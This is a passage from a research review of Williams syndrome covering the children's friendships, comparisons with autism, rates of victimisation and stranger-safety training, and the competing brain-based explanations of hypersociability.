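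However, not all of the children constantly looked for company. Seven parents said that their child tended to play alone or watch others play, and eight said that their child lost interest when playing with someone. A 15-year-old girl would be delighted when a friend came round, then leave the friend and go back to her own interests. An 11-year-old boy played by himself throughout a party and, according to his parent, had a great time. These accounts don't fit easily with the idea that the children's social drive is always high, because a child who found company rewarding in itself might be expected to stay with it. But games also require coordination, rules and taking turns, so a child might enjoy greeting a friend and then find the game too hard. Anxiety may also play a part, as six parents mentioned that their child became anxious in social situations.

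The children gave a happier account than their parents did. All 20 named at least one close friend, and 16 said that other children had never left them out. Several had a clear idea of what friendship involves. A 15-year-old said that friends are people who "are kind and they care about you", and a 16-year-old talked about checking whether a friend was all right and helping to sort out the problem. The two accounts could both be right, because parents tended to judge a friendship by whether the other child returned it and came to visit, while a child may count someone as a friend because they are nice to her at school. The children's interviews lasted only seven minutes on average, so there was little time to explore what they meant.

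Parents reported that the five children with strong, mutual friendships could also keep a conversation going and understood social boundaries. This suggests that skill may matter more than eagerness in keeping friends, although the same parents described both the friendships and the skills. Intellectual disability must account for part of the problem, since teenagers with other intellectual disabilities also have less close friendships than typical teenagers. But it may not account for all of it, because according to *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome*, people with the syndrome find it harder to form and maintain relationships than people with Down syndrome do.

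Only 27% of the families Gillooly and colleagues contacted took part, so the proportions may not hold for other families. The interviews are better evidence of how friendships succeed or fail than of how often they do.

### Is Williams syndrome the opposite of autism?

Popular accounts often present Williams syndrome as the opposite of autism. The Conversation's explainer *what is Williams syndrome?* says that the two seem like "polar opposites" in a basic sense, but warns that this leaves out the great variety within each group. Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2020), in *Autism and Williams syndrome*, examined the claim by reviewing research on social strengths and difficulties in both conditions. They concluded that the conditions share some features and differ in others. Likewise, some brain regions are affected in both conditions and others in only one.

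Williams syndrome and autism differ most clearly in how much contact people seek. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* describes the two conditions as quite different in sociability and attraction to faces. Vivanti, Hamner and Lee (2018), in *Neurodevelopmental Disorders Affecting Sociability*, agree that social motivation seems stronger than usual in Williams syndrome and weaker in autism, but they find that people with either condition have similar problems understanding others.

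The Swedish study compared 24 people with Williams syndrome, 24 with autism and 24 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). When parents described childhood social difficulties, the Williams syndrome group had a median score of 8, close to the autism group's 9 and far above the ADHD group's 2. But when trained assessors met the participants and rated their social behaviour, the Williams syndrome group's median was 2.5, close to the ADHD group's 2 and well below the autism group's 7.

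The researchers think that parents notice subtle difficulties that do not show up in a single session. An assessor is also unusually easy to talk to, because a patient adult who asks questions and listens to the answers can keep almost any conversation going. Intellectual disability may have raised the scores parents gave, since the average IQ was 57 in the Williams syndrome group and over 90 in the other two. But within each group, people with lower IQs did not have higher childhood scores, so disability is less likely to explain the whole difference.

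Estimates of how many people with Williams syndrome have autism vary partly because researchers count different things. In the largest study that used the assessors' test, 30% to 35% of 100 children scored above its cut-off for the autism spectrum, but a high score on one test is not a diagnosis. Other studies describe people who had come to doctors' attention because of autism. In one group of nine, all had been diagnosed with autism before anyone discovered that they had Williams syndrome, so we can't infer much about the syndrome in general from their severe symptoms.

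In their review of this research, *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, Katsarou and Kyvrakidou (2026) found firmer evidence for problems with conversation than for autism itself. People with the syndrome often speak fluently but have trouble with what linguists call *pragmatic* skills, such as taking turns, staying on a topic, or adjusting what they say to the listener and the occasion. One study that followed 14 children found that such problems persisted. Although the review was published in 2026, its main search ended in December 2022. It formally included only nine studies, some of them not peer-reviewed, and the reviewers registered their plan only after finishing the analysis. They note that several studies did not properly account for intellectual disability, which can itself cause trouble with conversation.

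Benítez Burraco and Niego (2021), in *Autism and Williams syndrome*, compared gene activity in the blood of people with autism, people with Williams syndrome and typical people. Many of the same genes had unusual activity in both conditions, and most of them had changed in the same direction, with larger changes in Williams syndrome. Blood is only an indirect guide to the brain, and some of these changes may have little to do with social behaviour, but if the two conditions were opposites at every level, one might expect the genes to have changed in opposite directions.

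On average, people with Williams syndrome seek much more contact than people with autism, but the two groups are fairly similar in how well they understand other people. The groups still overlap in how much contact they seek, because some autistic people are eager for company and some children with Williams syndrome would rather play alone at a party.

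## What harm follows, and can teaching prevent it?

Someone who talks to everyone will eventually talk to a person who means harm, and if they have trouble working out what others intend, they will find that person harder to spot. Researchers call the risk of being deceived, bullied, exploited or abused by other people *social vulnerability*. This risk depends on the surroundings as well as the person. Ridley (2024) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Sociability and Social Vulnerability in Williams Syndrome*, that English care policy now uses the term "adults at risk" instead of "vulnerable adults" for this reason.

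### How often people come to harm

Fisher, Moskowitz and Hodapp (2013), in *Differences in Social Vulnerability among Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder, Williams Syndrome, and Down Syndrome*, surveyed 103 parents and guardians of adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome (38), autism (29) or Down syndrome (36). The adolescents and adults were about 24 years old on average. Respondents filled in a questionnaire about risk factors, such as having few friends or believing unlikely claims, and answered an open question asking for an example of a time someone had victimised their son or daughter.

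According to Ridley, 79% of the parents in the Williams syndrome group described at least one incident. Teasing or persuasion was reported for 37%, theft or trickery over money for 37%, and physical or sexual abuse for 16% (six people). Women seemed to be at particular risk of sexual abuse. In a larger 2010 survey by Elison and colleagues, 15 of 92 parents and carers of adults with the syndrome said the person had experienced some form of sexual assault, and two-thirds worried about inappropriate sexual experiences.

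These counts cover each person's life so far, and parents can report only what they know. A man who doesn't realise that a friend has cheated him won't mention it at home, so the real rates may be higher.

Ridley also surveyed the parents of 32 children and young people with Williams syndrome and 35 typically developing ones. Of the 44 bad experiences listed in one questionnaire, those with Williams syndrome had been through seven on average, compared with two in the typical group, but the number varied from none to 20. Among those with Williams syndrome, 77% had been left out of activities by peers, compared with 40% of the typical group, and 58% had been bullied by someone they considered a friend, compared with 23%. Two of the 31 with Williams syndrome whose parents answered had been pressured to take part in sexual activity, and nobody in the typical group had.

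The commonest of these experiences involved other children, often ones the child already knew. Warnings about strangers would do nothing to prevent them.

In the survey, parents also reported excessive trust far more often than actual harm. Among parents of children with Williams syndrome, 94% said their child trusted strangers or people they hardly knew too much, and 81% said others could easily persuade the child to hand over money. But only 13% said someone had tricked or pressured the child into giving up money or possessions. Close supervision may keep that number low, in which case it could rise when the children grow up and carry their own money.

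Friendliness can also put people's work at risk. In a 1997 study of 19- to 39-year-olds with the syndrome, about 30% had a daytime occupation, such as a job or a voluntary placement. Supervisors of half of these people described problems that threatened the position, and these always included over-friendliness. Ridley points out that employers may be more accommodating now.

### How much of the risk comes from friendliness?

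Fisher and colleagues found that people with Williams syndrome, autism and Down syndrome came to harm at roughly equal rates. If friendliness were the main source of danger, the rate should be much higher in Williams syndrome than in autism, because autistic people on average seek less contact. *Socially vulnerable need specific interventions to stop abuse*, a medical news report on the study in The Hospitalist, gives figures for all three groups together, and subtracting the Williams syndrome group leaves combined figures for the other two. About 69% of the people with autism or Down syndrome had been through at least one incident, compared with 79% of those with Williams syndrome. For theft or trickery over money the figures were 29% and 37%, and for physical or sexual abuse 25% and 16%. The groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance.

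Equal rates don't show that friendliness is harmless, because the groups may have been at risk for different reasons. According to The Hospitalist, autistic people were less likely to have friends, who might have protected them. People with Down syndrome were more likely to be smaller and look different, which could make them a target. People with Williams syndrome were the most likely to be left alone by their parents for long periods or with members of the opposite sex. They were also more likely than the other groups to tell a parent or someone in authority when something questionable happened, which may have kept their rates lower. Ridley describes the same study differently, connecting the vulnerability of people with Williams syndrome to poor awareness of risk and to their appearance, so these group differences are less certain than the overall rates.

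*A Cross-Syndrome Approach to the Social Phenotype*, a paper in Ridley's thesis, compared more conditions. Parents of 262 children rated nine statements about vulnerability, for a total between 0 and 27. Children with Williams syndrome averaged 17.1, autistic children 17.8, children with fragile X syndrome (another genetic cause of intellectual disability) 16.8 and children with ADHD 14.8. These four averages did not differ reliably, but all were far above typical children's average of 6.1. Children whose parents called them aloof or passive scored as high as those who approached people actively but in unusual ways.

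How strongly that last result counts against blaming friendliness depends on what the questionnaire covers. Some of its nine statements are about trusting or talking to strangers, while others are about isolation and a lack of friends. A child who trusts everyone and a child whom nobody invites anywhere can get the same total for nearly opposite reasons.

Intellectual disability contributes to the risk. A 2012 review that Ridley cites found that adults with intellectual disability were 1.6 times as likely as non-disabled adults to have suffered violence in the past year. But when Lough and Fisher (2016) surveyed adults with Williams syndrome and their parents, they found that vulnerability did not vary reliably with intellectual ability, age, employment or living at home. Almost everyone with the syndrome has some cognitive difficulty, so this finding doesn't rule out intellectual disability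 as a cause, but it suggests that a milder disability gives little protection.

Difficulty with the give and take of social interaction was the best predictor of vulnerability among the young people in Ridley's survey. Those who had more trouble with self-control and planning, or with everyday skills, also tended to be more vulnerable. A strong wish for company may therefore be most harmful when a person has trouble judging other people. This wish probably affects the kind of risk people face, especially from strangers, more than the total amount.

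### Risk online

People with Williams syndrome who enjoy meeting strangers can meet many of them online without leaving home, and a typed message gives even fewer clues to a person's intentions than a face does. Researchers have good reason to worry about this, but they have far more evidence about harm that happens in person.

Online contact also has attractions. In Ridley's survey, 39% of the young people with Williams syndrome had no friends they saw outside school, compared with 3% of the typical group. But similar shares of the two groups had no friends they spoke to by phone or online: 32% of those with Williams syndrome and 37% of the typical group. The survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed how both groups kept in touch. Even so, a parent who takes away the phone may remove the part of the child's social life that is most like that of other children.

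The mother of a 14-year-old girl told Gillooly and colleagues that she was always checking her daughter's messages. Teaching might reduce the need for this. *The Effectiveness of Video Visual Scene Display-Assisted Behavioral Skills Training* describes a programme that taught autistic adults to respond to sexual approaches online by refusing, blocking the sender and reporting the incident. The participants came to treat these steps as rules, which could help them with other threats too. People with Williams syndrome might learn the same rules, but they could find it harder to block someone if they badly want to keep talking.

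### What young people know about strangers

A warning about strangers can fail because the person doesn't understand it, or because they understand it but don't act on it. Riby, Kirk and colleagues (2014), in *Stranger Danger Awareness in Williams syndrome*, tested understanding with two short silent films. In one, a man in a playground asks a boy to help find his lost dog. In the other, a man in a car tells a boy that his mother has had an accident and that he should come along. The researchers explained each story, then asked what the boy should do and why. They also asked what a stranger is.

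The participants were 16 young people with Williams syndrome, aged 8 to 17, and 16 typical children with similar verbal ability, who were over four years younger on average. The group with Williams syndrome averaged 27% on the researchers' measure of appropriate answers, and the younger children averaged 60%. An eight-year-old girl with the syndrome said that the boy in the story should help the man, "because he's lost him". A typical boy of the same age said no, "because he might be tricking him". The girl had followed the story and wanted to be kind, but she had missed the possibility that the man was lying.

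Scores in the Williams syndrome group ranged from 0 to 64%, and older participants did no better than younger ones. Those whose parents reported more trouble with other children tended to score lower. Answers earned full marks only if they included a good reason, so some participants may have known what to do but been unable to explain it. There was also no comparison group with other intellectual disabilities. If the findings hold, most young people with the syndrome don't learn caution just by growing older, and someone needs to teach them.

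Adults seem more likely to know the rule, but in the restaurant study that the National Elf Service summarised, what adults said they would do poorly predicted how many strangers they approached. Approaching someone at a dinner dance is usually harmless, though, so a more serious test is whether a person leaves with a stranger who asks them to.

### The staged test

Parents told Jones and colleagues in 2000 that they had tried to train their children not to talk to strangers, "to no avail". Fisher (2014), in *Evaluation of a stranger safety training programme for adults with Williams syndrome*, tested a structured method with 21 people at a residential summer camp. Seventeen were men, ages ranged from 16 to 48, and the average IQ was 71, higher than is usual for the syndrome.

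Fisher tested them with confederates, strangers to the participants who worked with the researchers. A confederate approached each participant at a place connected with the camp, such as a cafeteria, a restaurant or a hair salon, and suggested a walk, offered to buy an ice cream, or asked for help carrying something to a car. A research assistant watched from out of sight. If the participant agreed to go, the confederate claimed to have remembered a meeting and left alone. To pass, participants had to say no and walk at least five steps away. Telling a trusted adult earned an extra point but was not required.

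Only 2 of the 21 passed the first test. Eight agreed to go with the stranger. Most of the other 13 said no but stayed where they were, which gives a persistent stranger time to try again.

The training took half an hour a day for three days. A trainer explained what strangers are and how they might tempt someone away, then acted out good and bad responses with the camp counsellors. Participants said what the trainer had done right or wrong. Each participant then practised five times a day with a trainer or counsellor playing the stranger, and got praise or a prompt after every attempt. They learned to say no, walk away and tell a trusted adult.

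Many participants said at the start of the training that they would find it hard to refuse a stranger because they didn't want to seem rude or hurt the stranger's feelings. The trainers helped them work out polite refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that". Some people with the syndrome may therefore go along with strangers because saying no feels unkind, rather than because they want company.

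In practice on the first day, participants carried out 96% of the steps without help. Fisher trained one group before the other, so the later group was still untrained at the second staged test.

| Number who passed | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group trained first | 1 of 10, before training | 3 of 7, just after training | 5 of 10, three days after training |
| Group trained second | 1 of 11, before training | 1 of 11, still before training | 7 of 11, one day after training |

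Only seven of the first group took the second test because the researchers could not find the other three alone.

Fisher reports that 62% used the skills after training, but this counts anyone who passed at least once, and the first group had two chances. At the last test, 12 of the 21 (57%) passed, which is still a large improvement on two. Only one person agreed to leave with the stranger in that test, but that person had passed both earlier tests, so passing once does not guarantee that someone will pass again.

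The most direct comparison of trained and untrained people is the second test, which three of the seven trained people and one of the eleven untrained people passed. This comparison is weak on its own, because if training had no effect, the trained group would still get at least three of the four passes about one time in seven by chance. The second group provides better evidence that the training worked. Its members did no better with a second stranger before training, but most of them passed after it, so familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain the improvement.

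The first group's lower score may partly reflect where the second test took place. Many of its members met the stranger at a restaurant, where they may have been excited, and some may not yet have known who belonged to the camp. But people also meet real strangers when they are excited or confused. Participants had practised almost perfectly, yet nearly half still did not walk away from a real approach at the last test, so not knowing what to do was no longer the obstacle for most of them.

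Nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Fisher tested participants no more than three days after training, and could not test them again at home because they came from all over the country. The study also left out practice in the places where an approach might really happen, which had helped in earlier work with other groups. A programme that repeated the lessons for months, in the person's own neighbourhood, might do better.

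Participants often told an adult about the stranger, even when they had not refused or walked away. Many told several adults over the rest of the day. In earlier research with other disabled adults, reporting had been the hardest skill to teach. Fisher suggests that the participants with Williams syndrome wanted the praise they got for reporting. If so, the liking for attention that draws them into conversation with strangers may also make them good at reporting those strangers.

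### Protection and independence

Constant supervision can prevent some harm, but it also prevents much of what makes adult life enjoyable. In Ridley's survey, half of the parents said they never let their child spend time unsupervised with older people, and 81% never left the child alone overnight. Parents who rated their child as more vulnerable also tended to be more protective. They may have been responding sensibly to the risk, but protection may also make a child more vulnerable by leaving them with less practice in dealing with people. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these two effects.

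In 2016, Lough and colleagues interviewed a parent who said that their 14-year-old daughter would never be in a situation on her own. But the parent knew this could not last: "she's going to get older and you don't know what's going to happen". Another parent, in the study by Gillooly and colleagues, reminded a nine-year-old son every day that he could say hello to one particular girl but must not follow her around. If the parent missed a day, he forgot and followed her again. To become more independent, he would need something to replace the daily reminder.

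More freedom seems to bring more risk. Fisher and colleagues thought that the vulnerability of people with Williams syndrome was related to their greater independence from their parents, although Lough and Fisher found no difference between adults who lived at home and those who did not. But keeping people apart from the community is not clearly safer. A 2016 review of seven studies of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities identified both institutional care and greater participation in the community as risk factors. Isolation can also leave people without friends who would notice that something was wrong.

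This is a reason to teach safety during everyday life, with help that a family can gradually withdraw. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes*, a review of several conditions, likewise recommends support that reduces social vulnerability in Williams syndrome "whilst preserving independence". For example, an adult might learn to travel to work alone but agree to phone a relative before lending money to anyone. The right arrangement will differ from person to person, and an adult's wishes should count even when a parent would choose more protection.

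Some families have seen benefits from giving their children more independence. One parent told Gillooly and colleagues about taking a 13-year-old son to a youth club, where he was soon "just fully part of it", although he never had friends home for tea.

Adults with the syndrome also describe their social lives more favourably than their parents usually do. In a 2020 study by Fisher and colleagues, which Ridley cites, 98% could name a best friend. They described good friendships that gave them emotional support, and they did not report being lonely. Friendliness shouldn't get all the credit, since an outgoing manner can also put people off, but these friendships are valuable and a purely protective approach could destroy them. Most of these adults had no friend nearby, so seeing one may depend on being able to travel alone or finding someone willing to drive.

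## Is the cause a stronger drive, weaker social fear or weaker restraint?

The girl who hugged a stranger in a supermarket queue may have had a strong social drive, little social fear or weak restraint. The three explanations lead to different predictions about how people with Williams syndrome respond to faces and perform on tests of self-control.

| Explanation | Happy faces | Threatening faces | Tests of self-control |
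|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger social drive | Unusually strong response | Ordinary response | Ordinary performance |
| Weaker social fear | Ordinary response | Unusually weak response | Ordinary performance |
| Weaker restraint | Ordinary response | Ordinary response | Poor performance, even without people in the test |

Researchers have mostly studied fear, focusing on the amygdala, and restraint, focusing on the frontal lobes, which help people plan and control what they do. The amygdala is also involved in reward, so an unusual response there does not always indicate unusual fear.

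### Threatening faces and threatening scenes

*Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome* (Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and colleagues, 2005) was the first study of how the brain processes emotion in the syndrome. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that indicate how active each part of the brain is. The study scanned 13 people with Williams syndrome who had normal IQs, and a comparison group of similar age, sex and IQ. Normal IQs are rare in the syndrome, but choosing these participants meant that intellectual disability could not explain the results.

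In one task, participants saw three faces and chose which of two showed the same emotion as the third, either anger or fear. In another, they matched pictures of frightening scenes. The amygdala responded more to the faces than to the scenes in the comparison group, but more to the scenes in the group with Williams syndrome. The response in the Williams syndrome group was weaker than in the comparison group for threatening faces and stronger for threatening scenes, but about as strong overall.

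This would be expected if people with the syndrome had little fear of people but plenty of other fears. However, both groups found the faces harder to match than the scenes, so effort could explain some of the difference. Muñoz and colleagues (2009) retested the same people with a more demanding task. The amygdala still responded unusually strongly to threatening scenes, however hard the task was.

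Neither experiment could test for a stronger drive, because neither used happy faces. *Amygdala response to faces parallels social behavior in Williams syndrome* (2009) also raises the possibility that the weak response is not limited to threat. When participants had to tell faces apart, the amygdala became more active in both comparison groups but not in the 17 people with the syndrome.

### Fearful and happy faces

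*Genetic influences on sociability* (Haas, Mills and colleagues, 2009) found that in people with Williams syndrome, the amygdala responded less than usual to fearful faces and more than usual to happy ones. According to the university's account of the study, carried by Medical Xpress (2009), the result was the same when the comparison group had other developmental delays. Intellectual disability is therefore unlikely to explain it.

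The amygdala's weak response to fearful faces supports weaker social fear as the cause, while its strong response to happy faces supports a stronger drive. Haas suggested that people with the syndrome may find smiling faces "profoundly rewarding". But the amygdala responds to many things that matter to a person, so a strong response does not prove the person enjoys what they see.

If one of these responses causes people to approach strangers, it should be most unusual in those who approach strangers most. Haas, Hoeft and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in social behavior predict amygdala response to fearful facial expressions in Williams syndrome*, tested this in 12 adults with the syndrome. While in the scanner, the adults said whether each face was male or female. Their parents filled in the Salk sociability questionnaire. The researchers then tested three possibilities:

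- If people with the syndrome are drawn to everyone, those who approach others most should have an unusual amygdala response to faces in general.
- If they are especially responsive to feelings, those whom parents rate as most emotional and empathic should have an unusual response to emotional faces.
- If they lack social fear, those who approach strangers most should have a weak response to fearful faces.

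Only the last prediction held. The less a person's amygdala responded to fearful faces compared with neutral ones, the more that person approached strangers. The correlation was −.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Such a high figure is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the point in the amygdala where the relationship was strongest. The other two results are weak evidence against a stronger drive, because with only 12 people even large correlations can fail a strict statistical test. The strongest links between approaching others and responding to faces were equivalent to correlations of about .57 for faces in general and .72 for emotional faces. Haas and colleagues also did not test happy faces separately to see whether the people who responded to them most also approached strangers most.

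Another problem with using fearful faces to measure social fear is that a frightened person is usually not a danger to anyone. In Willis, Windsor and colleagues' *Situational Context and Perceived Threat Modulate Approachability Judgements to Emotional Faces* (2015), 52 typical adults rated fearful faces as no more threatening than neutral ones, and angry faces as much more threatening than either. When asked to imagine that a frightened-looking person had dropped a pile of books, they were willing to approach and offer help. A weak response to a fearful face could therefore mean that someone is less sensitive to another person's distress, or to a warning of danger nearby, without being less afraid of that person.

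A weak amygdala response to faces may also be common among sociable people in general. *Using novel control groups to dissect the amygdala's role in Williams syndrome* (Thornton-Wells, Avery and Blackford, 2011) compared people with the syndrome to two groups without it, one very outgoing and the other fearful by temperament. The Williams syndrome group's amygdala response to frightening social pictures was no weaker than the outgoing group's, but its response to frightening pictures without people was stronger than even the fearful group's.

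So the amygdala's strong response to non-social threats seems particular to Williams syndrome, while its weak response to social threats may simply go with being sociable. People may approach strangers because their amygdala responds weakly, or the response may weaken because they have had many friendly encounters.

### How quickly the brain notices a threat

People usually spot a frightened face among calm ones faster than a calm face among frightened ones. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* (Hirai, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people with Williams syndrome do the same. The researchers compared 13 people with the syndrome, aged 8 to 25, with 13 typical people of the same ages and 13 younger children of similar nonverbal ability. Participants searched a ring of five or nine faces for one with a different expression and pressed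 a button to indicate whether it was there, while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

People with Williams syndrome took longer to find the faces than typical people of their own age, as did the younger children. But all three groups found fearful faces faster than neutral ones, by amounts that did not differ reliably. Eye movements showed a similar pattern.

This result counts against one simple version of the fear explanation, in which people with the syndrome approach strangers because they fail to notice alarming expressions. It doesn't rule out the broader idea that they are insensitive to signs of danger. Hirai and colleagues point to a woman known as S.M., who does not have Williams syndrome and whose amygdala a rare disease had completely destroyed on both sides. She could also detect fearful faces normally, so passing this kind of test doesn't show that the amygdala is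 working as usual.

Shore and colleagues examined an even earlier stage. They recorded the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, which time responses much more precisely than fMRI, while participants decided whether they wanted to talk to the people in the photographs. Between 65 and 90 milliseconds after a face appeared, typical adults' brains responded more strongly to untrustworthy-looking faces than to trustworthy-looking ones. Those with the largest difference were the least willing to talk to people. In adults with Williams syndrome, the early responses to both kinds of face were about equal and were unrelated to willingness to talk.

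Slightly later, between 130 and 170 milliseconds, both groups responded more strongly to trustworthy faces. Researchers think this response reflects how rewarding a face is. In the group with Williams syndrome, people whose responses showed a larger difference in favor of trustworthy faces were more willing to talk to strangers, with a correlation of .60. The typical group showed no reliable relationship.

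These recordings fit a combination of weaker fear and stronger drive. People with Williams syndrome seem to lack an early reaction to faces that look untrustworthy, and the appeal of trustworthy-looking faces seems to have more influence on what they want to do. But their later response was no larger on average than that of typical adults, so it is not evidence that they find trustworthy-looking faces more rewarding.

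The participants' answers suggest the same thing. Adults with Williams syndrome answered "yes" more often to trustworthy faces than to untrustworthy ones, but answered "no" about equally often to both. Typical adults answered "no" more often to untrustworthy faces, but showed no reliable difference in how often they answered "yes". This might mean that people with the syndrome decide mainly by what attracts them and typical people by what puts them off. However, when the researchers compared the groups directly, they found no reliable difference in the pattern of answers.

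### A comparison with amygdala damage

The idea that an unusual amygdala could make people friendlier draws heavily on evidence from patients with brain damage. Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio (1998) found that people with damage to the amygdala rated strangers' faces as more trustworthy and approachable than other people did. Such patients can also be unusually friendly in person. A year later, Bellugi and colleagues reported high ratings from people with Williams syndrome, which suggested a parallel.

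Capitão, Sampaio and colleagues (2011), in *Williams syndrome hypersociability*, reasoned that if the two conditions were alike, people with Williams syndrome should have trouble recognising anger, fear and sadness, and should be as willing to approach angry people as happy ones. They compared 15 people with the syndrome, aged 9 to 21, with 15 typical people of the same age and 15 typical children of the same mental age. Participants named the emotions in 60 photographs of faces and then said how much they would like to talk to or play with each person.

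The group with Williams syndrome had trouble recognising negative expressions, but recognised anger as well as both comparison groups did. Anger is the expression that most directly signals a threat from the person showing it. General intellectual ability also predicted how well people did, so the difficulty with other expressions may have little to do with the amygdala in particular.

Other differences weaken the comparison further. People with Williams syndrome have an amygdala, and it responds more than usual to happy faces and frightening scenes. Hirai and colleagues cite a study in which people with the syndrome who had a larger right amygdala were more willing to approach people with negative expressions. One might have expected the opposite if they were friendly because they had too little working amygdala. The patients show that changes to the amygdala can make strangers seem more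 approachable, but people with Williams syndrome probably become friendly in a different way.

### Afraid of things but not of strangers

Low social fear can seem inconsistent with the high rates of anxiety in Williams syndrome. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dykens in which 57% of people with the syndrome worried excessively and 96% had symptoms of a specific phobia, an intense fear of a particular thing or situation. But in studies by Leyfer and colleagues and others, about half met the full criteria for the disorder.

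These findings are compatible if social fear and other fears can vary separately. Someone can be terrified of thunder but relaxed with strangers. Research on monkeys suggests that the two kinds of fear depend on partly separate brain systems. Monkeys whose amygdala was damaged soon after birth became more afraid of other monkeys and less afraid of other things. People with Williams syndrome have the reverse pattern, which is another reason not to treat the syndrome as a form of amygdala damage.

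Part of the explanation may lie in the connections between the amygdala and the front of the brain, which normally help to restrain the amygdala. In *White matter integrity deficits in prefrontal-amygdala pathways in Williams syndrome*, Avery, Thornton-Wells and colleagues (2011) found that the nerve fibres linking these areas were less well organised in people with the syndrome, and connected this with their non-social fears. Weaker control could easily explain why frightening scenes produce such a strong response, but it is harder to see why it would reduce the response to threatening faces, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

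People with the syndrome can also be anxious about other people, as some parents in the friendship study pointed out. A teenager may start a conversation with a stranger without hesitation and still worry for days about whether a friend is angry with her.

In *Absence of racial, but not gender, stereotyping in Williams syndrome children* (2010), Santos, Meyer-Lindenberg and Deruelle asked children to match good and bad qualities to people in pictures. Typical children tended to favour people with lighter skin, but children with Williams syndrome showed no reliable racial bias. Both groups held the usual stereotypes about boys and girls, so those with the syndrome were able to learn stereotypes. The researchers concluded that racial stereotyping depends on social fear, which is thought to be low in Williams syndrome, and that gender stereotyping does not.

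That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment measured stereotypes, not fear. Children with Williams syndrome may also be reluctant to say anything bad about anyone, or may have learned less about race from the people around them. And a weak bias can easily go undetected in a small group of children.

### Tests of restraint

Clinicians have good reason to suspect that weak restraint contributes to hypersociability. Many people with the syndrome have ADHD, although some have the mainly inattentive form, which involves less impulsive behaviour, as Meyer-Lindenberg, Mervis and Berman note in *Neural mechanisms in Williams syndrome* (2006). People with damage to the front of the brain can also become disinhibited with others. Capitão and colleagues add that people with Williams syndrome keep seeking contact even when others reject them, as if bad experiences had little effect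 on what they do next. But a strong desire for company could also explain this persistence.

The go/no-go task is a standard test of restraint. Participants press a key as fast as they can for a common signal but not for a rare one. Because they press nearly every time, they have to stop themselves when the rare signal appears. Capitão and colleagues gave four versions to the same people who had named emotions. In one, participants pressed for the letter A and held back for X. In the other three, they pressed for neutral faces and held back for happy, fearful or angry ones.

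Capitão and colleagues found no impairment in restraint in people with Williams syndrome compared with either group of typical people. Generally weak restraint should have led to more mistakes in every version of the task, and a specific difficulty resisting friendly faces should have led to the most trouble with the happy ones. The finding is surprising, since the average IQ in the Williams syndrome group was 53 and many people with the syndrome have attention problems.

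The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Each version had only ten signals to hold back a response, and each picture stayed on the screen for up to three seconds, so someone with poor restraint could have avoided mistakes by responding slowly. A photograph of a smiling face is also much less tempting than a person smiling back. Hirai and colleagues cite other research that suggests a problem with control, including ADHD-like difficulties and reduced activity in parts of the frontal lobes during a go/no-go task.

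Little and colleagues (2013) found that the four children most willing to approach strangers also had the weakest restraint. This helps to reconcile the results above, because weak restraint may make some people with the syndrome especially forward even if it is not why most of them are sociable. But those four children also had the lowest IQs, so weak restraint may not be what made them more willing to approach strangers.

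Brain scans have not settled the question. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps regulate approach behaviour, became more active when typical people matched faces, but not when people with Williams syndrome did. More activity in this region also went with less activity in the amygdala in typical people, but not in people with the syndrome. The researchers saw this as a failure of control, but because the region also helps people judge how rewarding something is, the same result could reflect a difference in what people want. Studies of the region's structure have also produced conflicting results, probably in part because they used different methods. One found less grey matter there than usual, and another found greater density.

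Weak restraint is also an incomplete explanation, because someone who hugs strangers for lack of restraint must already be inclined to hug them. Many people with ADHD act on impulse by interrupting, fidgeting or buying things they don't need, but they don't treat every stranger as a friend.

### Evidence for a stronger drive

That inclination could come from an ordinary liking for people or an unusually strong one. Eye-tracking research gives some support to the second possibility. According to *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome*, people with the syndrome look at faces for longer than typical people do. *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?*, a 2013 review, describes three features of the syndrome: a stronger social drive, unusual emotional sensitivity and a tendency for social things to stand out.

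Social drive is distinct from the tendency for social things to stand out, because people do not always enjoy what they look at. People watch a wasp in the kitchen without enjoying it. Someone may also look at a face for a long time because they find it hard to interpret or to look away from.

Personality questionnaires have a similar limitation. A parent who described a child to Klein-Tasman and Mervis as gregarious and not shy could have meant that the child loved company, was not afraid of it, or both. Haas and Reiss (2012), in *Social brain development in Williams syndrome*, cite observations that children with the syndrome make more effort to engage others than autistic children do. But autistic children on average seek less contact than typical children, so this comparison can't show that children with Williams syndrome seek more contact than typical children do.

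Better evidence for a stronger drive comes from children who make an effort to get attention. Doyle and colleagues observed toddlers using toys to draw in an unfamiliar adult, and the schoolchildren in the storytelling study worked to hold a listener's attention. Neither a lack of fear nor weak restraint would explain this effort. There is also some evidence that people with the syndrome learn better when feedback is social.

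A stronger social drive does not easily explain why some children in the friendship study soon lost interest in a visiting friend, unless they found the start of an encounter more rewarding than the rest.

We have learned little about the drive from brain imaging so far, because most studies have focused on the amygdala. In *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, Dichter, Damiano and Allen (2012) identify the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, as the centre of the system that motivates people to seek rewards. A direct test would measure whether the nucleus accumbens responds more to a smile than to money or food in people with Williams syndrome, and whether this difference is larger than in other people.

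### Several causes at once

None of the three explanations fits all of these results. If people with the syndrome had only a stronger drive, the amygdala should respond normally to threatening faces, but it responds weakly. A lack of social fear alone would not easily explain why the amygdala responds so strongly to happy faces, or why toddlers work to get an adult's attention. Weak restraint has the least support as a general cause, though it may matter a great deal for some people.

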